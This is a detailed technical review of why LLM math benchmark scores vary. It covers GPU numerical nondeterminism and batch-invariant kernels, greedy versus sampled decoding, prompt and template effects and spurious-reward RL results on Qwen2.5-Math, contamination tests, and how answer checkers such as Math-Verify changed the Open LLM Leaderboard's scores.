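Running a model entirely in FP32 makes greedy scores almost perfectly repeatable, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the parameters in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. This keeps the calculations at FP32 precision and uses 34% less memory than running entirely in FP32.

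On the six A100 setups, R1-Distill-7B with LayerCast scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 every time, the same as in FP32. On MATH-500 it scored 86.6% or 86.8%, whereas its BF16 scores ranged from 85.4% to 88.6%.

LayerCast saves memory but apparently little time. Yuan and colleagues say on their project page that it runs much faster than full FP32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) disputes this, because the speed of generating text depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the parameters from memory, and LayerCast still reads a full FP32 copy for each multiplication. The paper also describes LayerCast's results as only statistically reproducible, because FP32 reduces the effects of calculation order without fixing the order. The paper's own method runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the state of the art.

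### Batch size as the cause

Thinking Machines Lab agrees that the problem comes from the order of addition but disagrees about why the order changes. Yuan and colleagues had written that parallel threads on a GPU can give different results depending on the order in which they execute. If so, the same calculation could give a different result each time it runs, depending on which core finished first.

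The post argues that adding results in order of arrival plays no part in ordinary text generation. Some GPU programs do this, but the kernels that a language model uses to generate text normally do not. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. Answers can change because the batch size changes. A server groups requests that arrive together, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the way the kernels split their sums depends on the batch size. The same requests, grouped in the same way, would give the same answers again.

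The effect of batch size is irregular. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B one prompt alone and in four batches. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer changed at token 58, but in batches of 32 and 128 it matched the answer to the prompt alone.

This account fits the measurements by Yuan and colleagues well, because they varied the batch size, the number of cards and the type of card, all of which can change how kernels split a sum. They now explain the effect in much the same way on their project page, without mentioning thread timing.

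Thinking Machines Lab proposes solving this with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, the kernel uses one configuration for every batch size. For attention, the step in which the model uses the earlier text, the kernel fixes the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. It would split 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

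This removes only one of the three hardware effects that Yuan and colleagues measured. The post does not cover sums across several GPUs, and according to it, results may still differ between hardware and software versions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces kernels that also give identical results on different numbers of GPUs. Its team overlaps with Yuan's.

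### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, both adopted batch-invariant kernels within a year, but neither uses them by default. In late 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page of its documentation, still describes the feature as a beta version. The models tested with it include many small ones, such as Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also describes a mode that users must switch on.

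The modes work better for some models than for others. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens stayed identical, bit for bit, when the batch and other details of processing changed. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every test, as did SGLang's with one of the two attention kernels they tried. With Gemma3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, both modes failed some tests of every kind. When only the batch changed, 65% to 86% of its comparisons matched, depending on the software and kernel. A mismatch in the last bit may not change the token, but an evaluator cannot assume that answers will be identical with the mode on.

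The deterministic modes are also slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which introduced SGLang's mode, recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the newest measurements. The table shows how long deterministic runs took relative to normal ones. The tests measured time in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

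| Test | Model | GPUs | Software | Time relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 1 | modified vLLM | 1.6 |
| LMSYS, 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 1 | SGLang | 1.3 on average |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | SGLang | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-70B | 4 | SGLang | 1.6 to 6.3 |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-70B | 4 | vLLM | 2.8 to 10.3 |

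Xin and colleagues' own system, Detent, keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes only the choice between them. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal on the two larger models. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may be why companies rarely use deterministic modes for live services. Someone testing a small model on one GPU has no customers waiting, so even a run that takes 50% longer is a reasonable trade for a score that others can reproduce.

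On a large, easy benchmark, the score may hardly change even without such a mode. Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K through ordinary SGLang with greedy decoding at three levels of load. Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 questions and its final answer on 33. But gains and losses nearly cancelled, so its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

### Whether greedy decoding is a good measure

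A greedy score that repeats exactly can still be a poor measure of a model. With greedy decoding, R1-Distill-7B scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 in all six FP32 setups on the A100s, but it averaged about 54% when Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, also in FP32. On MATH-500 it scored about 87% with greedy decoding and 91% with sampling.

Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, found even larger gaps for R1-Distill-1.5B. In October 2026 they published results for two small models, before and after reinforcement learning, using both kinds of decoding. The sampled scores average four attempts per question at a temperature of 0.6. These are the results for the models before training:

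| Model | Benchmark | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | MATH-500 | 83.1 | 67.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Average of six benchmarks | 53.6 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average of six benchmarks | 19.9 | 22.8 |

Jiang and colleagues reported a gap of 12 to 18 points for R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged over the six benchmarks, except for the version trained on the full dataset, where the gap was 10.5 points. After training, Qwen2.5-Math's two averages differed by at most 1.7 points.

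Greedy decoding also made results vary more between training seeds. Jiang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B with four seeds for each method and report that the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.4–1.0 points with sampling to 2.7–9.6 with greedy decoding. The greedy evaluation used one attempt instead of four, but that can at most double the evaluation noise, so it does not explain most of the increase. In one comparison of four ways to select training problems, Jiang and colleagues' own method ranked first with sampling and third with greedy decoding.

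They attribute the gap to repetition. Once a model has repeated a phrase several times, the most probable continuation is often to repeat it again, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. With sampling, the model occasionally draws a different token and breaks the loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested this on AIME 2024 and 2025. Every reasoning model in the study sometimes looped at temperature zero, and smaller models looped more often than larger ones in the same family.

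But loops may not explain the whole gap. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on training problems, about a fifth of greedy answers ended in a loop for both models, yet greedy decoding did not lower Qwen2.5-Math's average. The token limit was also the same for Qwen2.5-Math in both cases, while R1-Distill-1.5B could use 32,768 tokens when sampling but only 12,288 with greedy decoding, so some of its greedy answers may have been cut off. Yuan and colleagues kept the limit at 32,768 throughout for R1-Distill-7B. The smaller gaps they found, 11 points on AIME 2024 and 4 on MATH-500, are therefore better evidence that greedy decoding itself lowers the scores of such models.

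Greedy decoding works well for models that write shorter answers. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) compared it with the average of six single-sample runs for several ordinary instruction-following models. Greedy scores on GSM8K and MATH were about equal or slightly higher, and the largest advantage was 2.8 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH.

Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs where the budget allows, and using FP32 for a single greedy run. Sampled runs can also be repeatable. SGLang's deterministic mode works at temperatures above zero because it derives each random draw from a seed supplied with the request. An evaluator can average 64 sampled answers per question and publish the seeds, and others with the same hardware and software should be able to reproduce each answer.

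## Qwen2.5-Math and gains measured from a low baseline

Qwen2.5-Math is a family of models that Alibaba built for mathematics. In 2025 its base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters became the usual starting point for academic papers on reinforcement learning, and several of these papers reported gains of 20 points or more on MATH-500. But before any reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model scores from 49% to 72% on MATH-500, depending on the text around each question. Training that starts from the bottom of this range can add many points just by teaching the model to respond properly to one prompt format.

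### Base models, templates and prompts

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran several models on MATH-500 with and without the official chat template, using greedy decoding.

| Model | Type | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base | 72.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | 67.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | follows instructions | 83.6 | 82.2 |
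| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | follows instructions | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | follows instructions | 43.6 | 38.8 |

The template lowers the scores of both base models by more than 20 points and those of the others by less than 5. A base model learns from web pages and books, where a solution often follows a problem. The template instead presents the problem as one side of a conversation, a form of text the model has not learned to continue. Hochlehnert and colleagues had found the reverse for models trained to follow instructions, which did worse without their template.

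The wording of the prompt matters too. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts and recorded how many of its answers the checker could parse.

| Prompt | MATH-500 | Parsable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9% |
| The label "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt | 61.6 | 93.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, from a training project | 63.2 | 85.4% |
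| Placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1% |

The placeholder text is "Lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a page. The model scored 19.4 points higher with it than with Qwen's own prompt, though other irrelevant texts did not always help. Easier parsing accounts for only roughly 5 of the 19 points, because the checker could parse only 5.2% more of the answers. The prompt that made the most answers parsable came third.

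The prompt must therefore also change how the model works on the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it can't run the code and has to predict what it would print. With the default prompt, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) When Shao and colleagues made the model start each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version rose from 36.2% to 60.4%. The same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so it only helps models that are good at predicting what their code would print.

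Qwen2.5-Math also tends to repeat itself more than Llama or OLMo models do. Shao and colleagues trained it with a reward for any answer that did not repeat a string more than ten times, and this alone improved its scores on MATH-500 and AMC.

### Training with random and wrong rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning on math problems, the model writes several answers to each question. A checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Shao and colleagues replaced the checker with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on the problems used for DeepScaleR, with 16 answers per question, and changed only the reward.

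| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2 |

For the third row, they had the untrained model answer each training problem 64 times and kept the problems where its most common answer was wrong. They then rewarded only responses that gave that wrong answer. Those responses may still contain mostly sound reasoning, which could explain part of the gain.

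On AIME 2024, the last three rewards each added about 10 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5-Math's release, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the effects of the others ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Models from other families also gained little from bad rewards. Ai2's OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and random rewards lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score.

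It is not obvious why rewarding answers at random should have any effect. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If the rewards are random, these changes cancel out on average, even for a model that is usually right.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. In their set-up the limit was 20% of the token's earlier probability in either direction. Once a probability has risen past the upper limit, only updates that lower it count, and once it has fallen past the lower limit, only those that raise it do. A token with a probability of 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, so the corrections are balanced. For a token at 85% the limits are 68% and 102%. Its probability can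 never reach the upper limit, so clipping can correct it upward but not downward.

Over many updates, the model does more of what it already did most often. The share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code rose from 65% to more than 90%. With clipping turned off, random rewards produced no improvement on average, though some runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good choices. GRPO pushed the model towards whichever choice it was already more likely to make, whereas a standard policy-gradient method did not.

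### Re-examining the baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's score for its untrained model with the score in Qwen's own reports or in the standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers gave the untrained model a much lower score than these sources did, and in quite a few the trained model scored below the higher baseline. They suspected that the low baselines came from unsuitable answer formats, weak parsing, poorly chosen temperatures and short token limits.

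For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the corrected baseline was 64.3% instead of 49.4%. In its summary of the paper, *Spurious Rewards*, the chip company Graphcore's research team subtracts this 15-point difference from each reported gain. That leaves gains of about 15 points for correct rewards, 10 for wrong ones, 5 for random ones and none for the boxed-answer reward. The prompt seems to explain most of the difference between the baselines. When Shao and colleagues used the prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues, the untrained model scored 61.6%, about 12 points above the original baseline.

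Another of the seven papers reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single math problem raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. The sentence about Python had raised the untrained model's score to 60.4%, so a change of prompt could have produced nearly two thirds of the gain. Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, discusses a stranger result from the same experiments, in which the model gained 27.4 points from a training term that only makes its choice of tokens more varied, with no reward for the outcome.

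Subtracting a corrected baseline can understate the gain, however. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not re-run the models. If better settings also raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the original gain would be intact. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that some of Qwen's official scores come from prompts with worked examples, so it is not fully fair to compare them with the scores of a trained model tested without examples.

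Shao and colleagues largely answer this objection with their own experiments. They repeated the training with different prompts, using each one for both training and testing. The untrained model scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt, 55.8% with the "Math Problem:" label and 63.2% with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, but the trained models had similar scores. A better prompt therefore raised the score before training much more than the score after it, which made the gain smaller.

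### Can the model finish the question?

Wu and colleagues argue for another explanation of the gains, which is that Qwen2.5 had seen the MATH-500 questions in its training data and reinforcement learning helped it retrieve the answers. To test whether models had seen the questions, they gave them the first part of each one and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks for how many values of n 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

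The table shows how often each base model reproduced the rest of a question exactly when given the first 60% of it. The AMC set here has 83 questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

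Qwen2.5-Math-7B could hardly have reproduced half of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each question without having trained on the questions. It completed none of the questions in AIME 2025 or this version of LiveMathBench, both of which appeared after the model. The results depend on how much of each question the models see. When they saw 80% of each AIME 2025 question, even Llama completed 10% of them, probably because contest questions often end with stock phrases.

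The researchers also counted how often a model reached the correct answer from a partial question. Given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly and Llama-3.1-8B only 2.4%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B solves just 1.6% even when it sees the whole question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison. Its score falls from 43.6% with full questions to 15.0% with partial ones, so it keeps about a third, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps about three quarters.

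A low completion rate does not prove that a model is free of contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the questions, but Qwen3-8B, the version with further training, completed only 5.8%. The further training seems to have hidden the memorized questions, since it is unlikely to have erased every trace of them.

The earlier study *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) avoided this problem by using a new test, GSM1k. Human writers composed its roughly 1,200 problems to match GSM8K in difficulty, number of steps and size of the answers. The problems are entirely new, unlike those in later benchmarks that change the names and numbers in GSM8K questions. A model that has learned the arithmetic should do about equally well on GSM1k and GSM8K.

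The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 points (13 in the first version of the paper). Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models, many of them small, tended to drop at almost every size, while the strongest commercial models barely changed. With this many questions, the difference between the two sets has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance does not explain the largest drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions also tended to drop more, but the relationship was moderate. Even the models with clear drops could solve many of the new problems, so they had learned some arithmetic in addition to the benchmark.

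### New arithmetic problems

Wu and colleagues needed an uncontaminated test that they could also train models on, so they wrote a program that generates random calculations. The resulting set, RandomCalculation, has problems of 1 to 20 steps built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. These problems cannot have been in Qwen2.5's training data, because the program created them after the models' release.

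One of the answers is 8586.00036544592. A model would almost never match such a number exactly, so a reward of 0 or 1 would teach it very little. For the correct-reward condition, they therefore gave partial credit. If a is the model's answer, b the reference and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1)

If the reference answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 loses 0.25 for absolute error and 0.0025 for relative error, leaving a reward of about 0.75.

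Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step calculations and once with ten. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, which they attribute to the model learning the answer format, and the gains faded on the ten-step problems. When they reversed the rewards so that correct answers earned nothing, performance collapsed.

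Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards work on MATH-500 because of contamination, not strong mathematical ability. The experiment does not fully support this. Novelty is not the only difference between long decimal calculations and contest problems, and a habit such as writing out code may help less with the calculations. If clipping is the mechanism, random rewards should also produce little gain when the model has no strong preference for a useful method. Wu and colleagues accept that clipping is the mechanism, but they disagree with Shao and colleagues about whether it strengthens memorised answers or a habit of reasoning in code in Qwen2.5-Math.

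### Format, memory and learning

Shao and colleagues report that training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 78.5%, but the untrained model scored 68.8% with the placeholder prompt. A change of prompt can therefore produce about two thirds of the gain (19.4 of 29.1 points). The other 9.7 points have a standard error of at most about 3, so correct rewards did add something. Training with random rewards reached 70.8%, 2 points above the untrained model with the placeholder, a difference that could easily be chance.

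The effect of memory is harder to separate, because it may already be part of the 68.8%. Wu and colleagues argue that a base model scores well without the template because it can recall the solutions. But leaving out the template also helped on benchmarks with almost no sign of memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score over 16 attempts rose from 5.8% to 9.5% on LiveMathBench and from 8.9% to 11.4% on Minerva. Qwen2.5-7B could complete fewer than half as many MATH-500 questions as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet it scored only 4.6 points lower without the template. Recall probably contributes to the MATH-500 scores, but it is unlikely to explain most of the template's effect. A more direct test would compare the gains on questions the model can complete with those on questions it cannot.

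A model can also memorise more than final answers. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped using code when they retold the same problem as a different story. The model may have learned solution methods tied to familiar wording, which is somewhere between memorising the benchmark and understanding the mathematics.

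Later work has added evidence but has not settled the dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems are uncontaminated because they do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That does not address the contamination that Wu and colleagues found in the test questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens instead of problems and rewarded it at random. Adding a short instruction to solve a math problem sharply changed the final accuracy. Since this training contained no real problems to recall, the result supports the idea that random updates can strengthen a general way of responding.

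*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, describes the question as still open. It cites a study in which random rewards also helped models outside the Qwen family and clipping bias was too small to explain the gains. The studies use different prompts, clipping and models, so their results are hard to combine.

Even the part of a gain that depends on correct rewards may not reflect a new ability. *MATH-Beyond*, by Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, reports that existing base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when given enough attempts, such as 1,024 per question. Similarly, DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model nearly disappeared with ten attempts. A model that reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally is more useful, but it has not necessarily learned new mathematics.

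In the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. Such a control would also help interpret Olmicro's 40-point rise on MATH-500, because the scores before and after training do not show how many of those points the untrained model would have gained from a better prompt.

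## The answer checker of the Open LLM Leaderboard

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, easier parsing explained only about a quarter of the gap between the best and worst prompts. The answer checker mattered far more on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models hosted by Hugging Face. After Hugging Face replaced the checker in February 2025, the math scores of some model families doubled or nearly tripled.

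Hugging Face set up the leaderboard because its researchers found it almost impossible to reproduce published scores. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that papers and announcements often came without code, or with prompts chosen to give one model its best chance. The leaderboard tested every model on the same questions, in the same order and with the same settings.

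From June 2024 the leaderboard's math test was MATH-Hard, the 1,324 most difficult problems in the MATH collection. Each prompt began with five solved examples, and the model had to end its answer with the same wording as the examples, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The rule applied to every model, but it favoured those that copied the wording.

### How a checker reads an answer

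A checker first has to find the answer. The leaderboard's old checker looked only for the closing sentence. Its replacement, Math-Verify, looks for mathematical expressions in several forms, including boxed answers and plain numbers. If it finds more than one, it tries the last one first, according to *Math-Verify*, the program's entry in the Ecosyste.ms software catalogue.

The checker then converts the text into a mathematical object, usually with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. "14 + 7√2" and "7√2 + 14" become the same sum. Finally, it tests whether this object equals the reference answer. For two expressions, it can subtract one from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero, or compare their values to several decimal places. For two sets, it compares the members.

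A correct answer can fail at any of these steps. Every example except the last comes from Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), and the old checker rejected them. A checker that only compares text would reject the last one.

| Model's answer | Equivalent to | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| "So it's 1/9" | 1/9 | No closing sentence |
| "Concluding he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box | 5 | A box instead of the closing sentence |
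| (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | the same intervals | The parser cannot read intervals |
| 7√0.5 | 7√(1/2) | The checker does not calculate the values |
| k = 1 | 1 | The checker does not ignore "k =" |
| {4, 1} | {1, 4} | The text is in a different order |

A checker that requires a boxed answer would also reject the first answer, and one that compares "5 cars" with "5" would reject the second because of the unit.

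Loose checkers make the opposite mistake of marking wrong answers correct. The answer to the problem about Natalia's clips is 72. Suppose a model ends with "She sold 96 clips altogether. Check: 96 − 24 = 72." A checker that takes the last number in the text would accept this response. The checking code that Ant Group (2025) published with its AReaL training software has an option to take the last number, but uses it only for the reference solution, not for the model's answer.

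Sometimes it isn't obvious what a checker should accept. Math-Verify treats 0.333333 as equal to 1/3, which is sensible for most purposes but lenient if the question asks for an exact value.

### The re-scored ranking

Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. On average, a model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. Scores rose most in algebra and prealgebra, by 8.27 and 6.93 points, probably because answers in these subjects are often sets or matrices. A few models gained nearly 90 points in these two subjects, so the old checker must have rejected almost all their answers there.

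Qwen models more than doubled their scores. DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs, as they usually put the answer in a box, which the old checker could not read. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places in the math ranking, with models derived from Qwen just below them. In the overall ranking, which combined six benchmarks, the top four kept their places, but many models further down climbed 200 places or more.

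Large models had lost points in the same way. In the forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed asked why this 72-billion-parameter model scored so much lower on MATH than its base model. The leaderboard team replied that the instruct model had not used the required sentence, so even its correct answers did not count. The team gave SandInTheDunes a similar explanation in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, and added that the instruction-following Llama 3.1 models had the same problem. Base models tend to continue the pattern of the solved examples, whereas models trained to follow instructions often keep the answer style they learned in training.

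A higher score does not by itself show that a checker is more accurate, since a checker that accepted every answer would give every model 100%. Hugging Face's announcement lists correct answers that the old checker missed, but gives no count of wrong answers that Math-Verify accepts. Qwen's results and checker provide some independent support for the new scores. Hugging Face first noticed the problem because Qwen models scored far below the results that Qwen had published. The program's own page, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, also compares three checkers. The old one, from the Harness software behind the leaderboard, gave a score of 8.0%, while Qwen's separately written checker gave 12.9% and Math-Verify gave 13.3%.

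On 14 March 2025, a month after the re-scoring, Ben Burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". *OpenEvals*, the page of Hugging Face's evaluation team, lists it as an archived project that had evaluated more than 11,000 models since 2023. Newer small models such as Qwen3.5 and Olmicro therefore have no score from it, and people who test them have to choose a checker themselves.

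### Checkers that change with the software

Zhang, Li and Fan (2024) complained in *MARIO Eval* that each math dataset came with its own checker, and that researchers changed these checkers without systematically reporting it. Even a single benchmark can have several checkers. The UK AI Security Institute's version of *MATH* for its testing software offers three: a language model that judges equivalence, a comparison using SymPy, and a comparison using simple text rules. In May 2026 the software's developers were still correcting how it handles the dollar signs around LaTeX formulas.

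PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, includes a program that rewards correct MATH answers during reinforcement learning. If Math-Verify is installed, the program tests whether answers are mathematically equivalent. Otherwise, it only compares the text after removing surrounding spaces. Two teams could therefore run the same training code and reward different answers.

The checker's version matters too. According to the release notes in Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, version 0.8.0 changed how the program reads boxes that contain units or percentages, and answers with more than one box. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a forum user says they could not reproduce the leaderboard's score for AceMath-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, with the latest Harness, and asks which version and options the leaderboard used. A different checker is one possible cause, but the post does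 not establish it.

AIME avoids most of these problems because its answers are whole numbers. That may be one reason the two evaluation frameworks Hochlehnert and colleagues compared gave AIME scores so close that chance could explain the difference.

Some evaluators now use a language model as the checker. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes this because symbolic comparison still fails on some ways of writing an answer. The MATH-500 code in *math500*, from Stanford's Hazy Research group, uses a language model first and switches to extraction rules if that fails. If the model is unavailable for part of a run, the final score can combine results from two different checkers.

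### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the checker?

With a strict checker, a new prompt can change a model's score just by changing the form in which the model writes its answers. This complicates an older finding that models are very sensitive to prompt formats.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023) changed only prompt details such as punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, with models including LLaMA-2 and Falcon-7B. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and with LLaMA-2-13B it reached 76 points on one task. In another case, writing "comment" and "answer" in lower case instead of capitals raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. The tasks were classification and multiple choice, not math problems.

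One of the two scoring methods, prefix matching, checks whether the model's text begins with the expected answer. The other, probability ranking, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the permitted answers and takes the highest, without having the model write anything. Changing one detail of the format moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases with prefix matching, but in only 11% with probability ranking. The scoring method therefore accounted for a good part of the sensitivity to format.

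Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that probability ranking is unreliable too. This method became standard for base models, which could not always produce a clean answer, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* explains. But if a prompt leads a model to start its response with "The answer is", then A, B, C and D may all have low probabilities at the start of the response. The highest-ranked letter may then be a poor predictor of the answer the model would have written.

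To test this, Hua and colleagues gave seven models twelve prompt templates on each of six benchmarks, and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge the written answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% with probability ranking, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points. With the judge it was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 0.17, but twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the range was probably 0.017.)

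On MATH, however, the rule-based checker already simplified expressions and tested equivalence, and replacing it with the judge made almost no difference. Hua and colleagues measured how well the order of the seven models agreed between templates, on a scale where 1 means the same order. The average was 0.959 with the checker and 0.965 with the judge. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of seven gives 0.964, so both averages correspond to roughly one such swap between any two templates. That is a small change to the ranking as a whole, but it could matter to someone choosing between two similar models.

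Results on individual questions can also change while the total stays stable. Human annotators marked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH questions under all twelve templates, and the verdict was the same every time on 68% of the questions. Hua and colleagues present this as strong agreement, but even with human marking, the result changed at least once on the other 16 questions. The MATH templates used different solved examples as well as different labels, so wording alone may not explain all 16.

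The judge also made some mistakes on these answers. Its chance-corrected agreement with the annotators' majority was 0.86 on MATH and 0.98 on ARC-Challenge, where 1 is perfect agreement. Hua and colleagues are persuasive about multiple-choice tests, but their MATH results mainly show that a good rule-based checker can do as well as a judge.

Prompts can also change how well a small model solves the problems, as most of the 19-point gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggests, but milder changes of wording have much smaller effects. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, January 2026) tested five paraphrases of the system prompt, the general instructions before each question. It evaluated Qwen2.5-1.5B before, during and after reinforcement learning, using greedy decoding on the shorter MATH-500 questions.

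| Stage of training | Average score | Lowest and highest of five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.8 | 30.8–33.2 |
| Checkpoint 500 | 38.8 | 36.6–40.0 |
| Checkpoint 1000 | 38.3 | 36.8–39.8 |
| End of training | 40.2 | 39.5–41.4 |

Changing the prompt moved the score by 2 to 3 points, while training raised the average by 8.4 points. With at most 500 questions, a score near 32% has a standard error of about 2 points, so such differences between prompts are unsurprising. The test could not rank the two middle checkpoints, because their order depends on the prompt.

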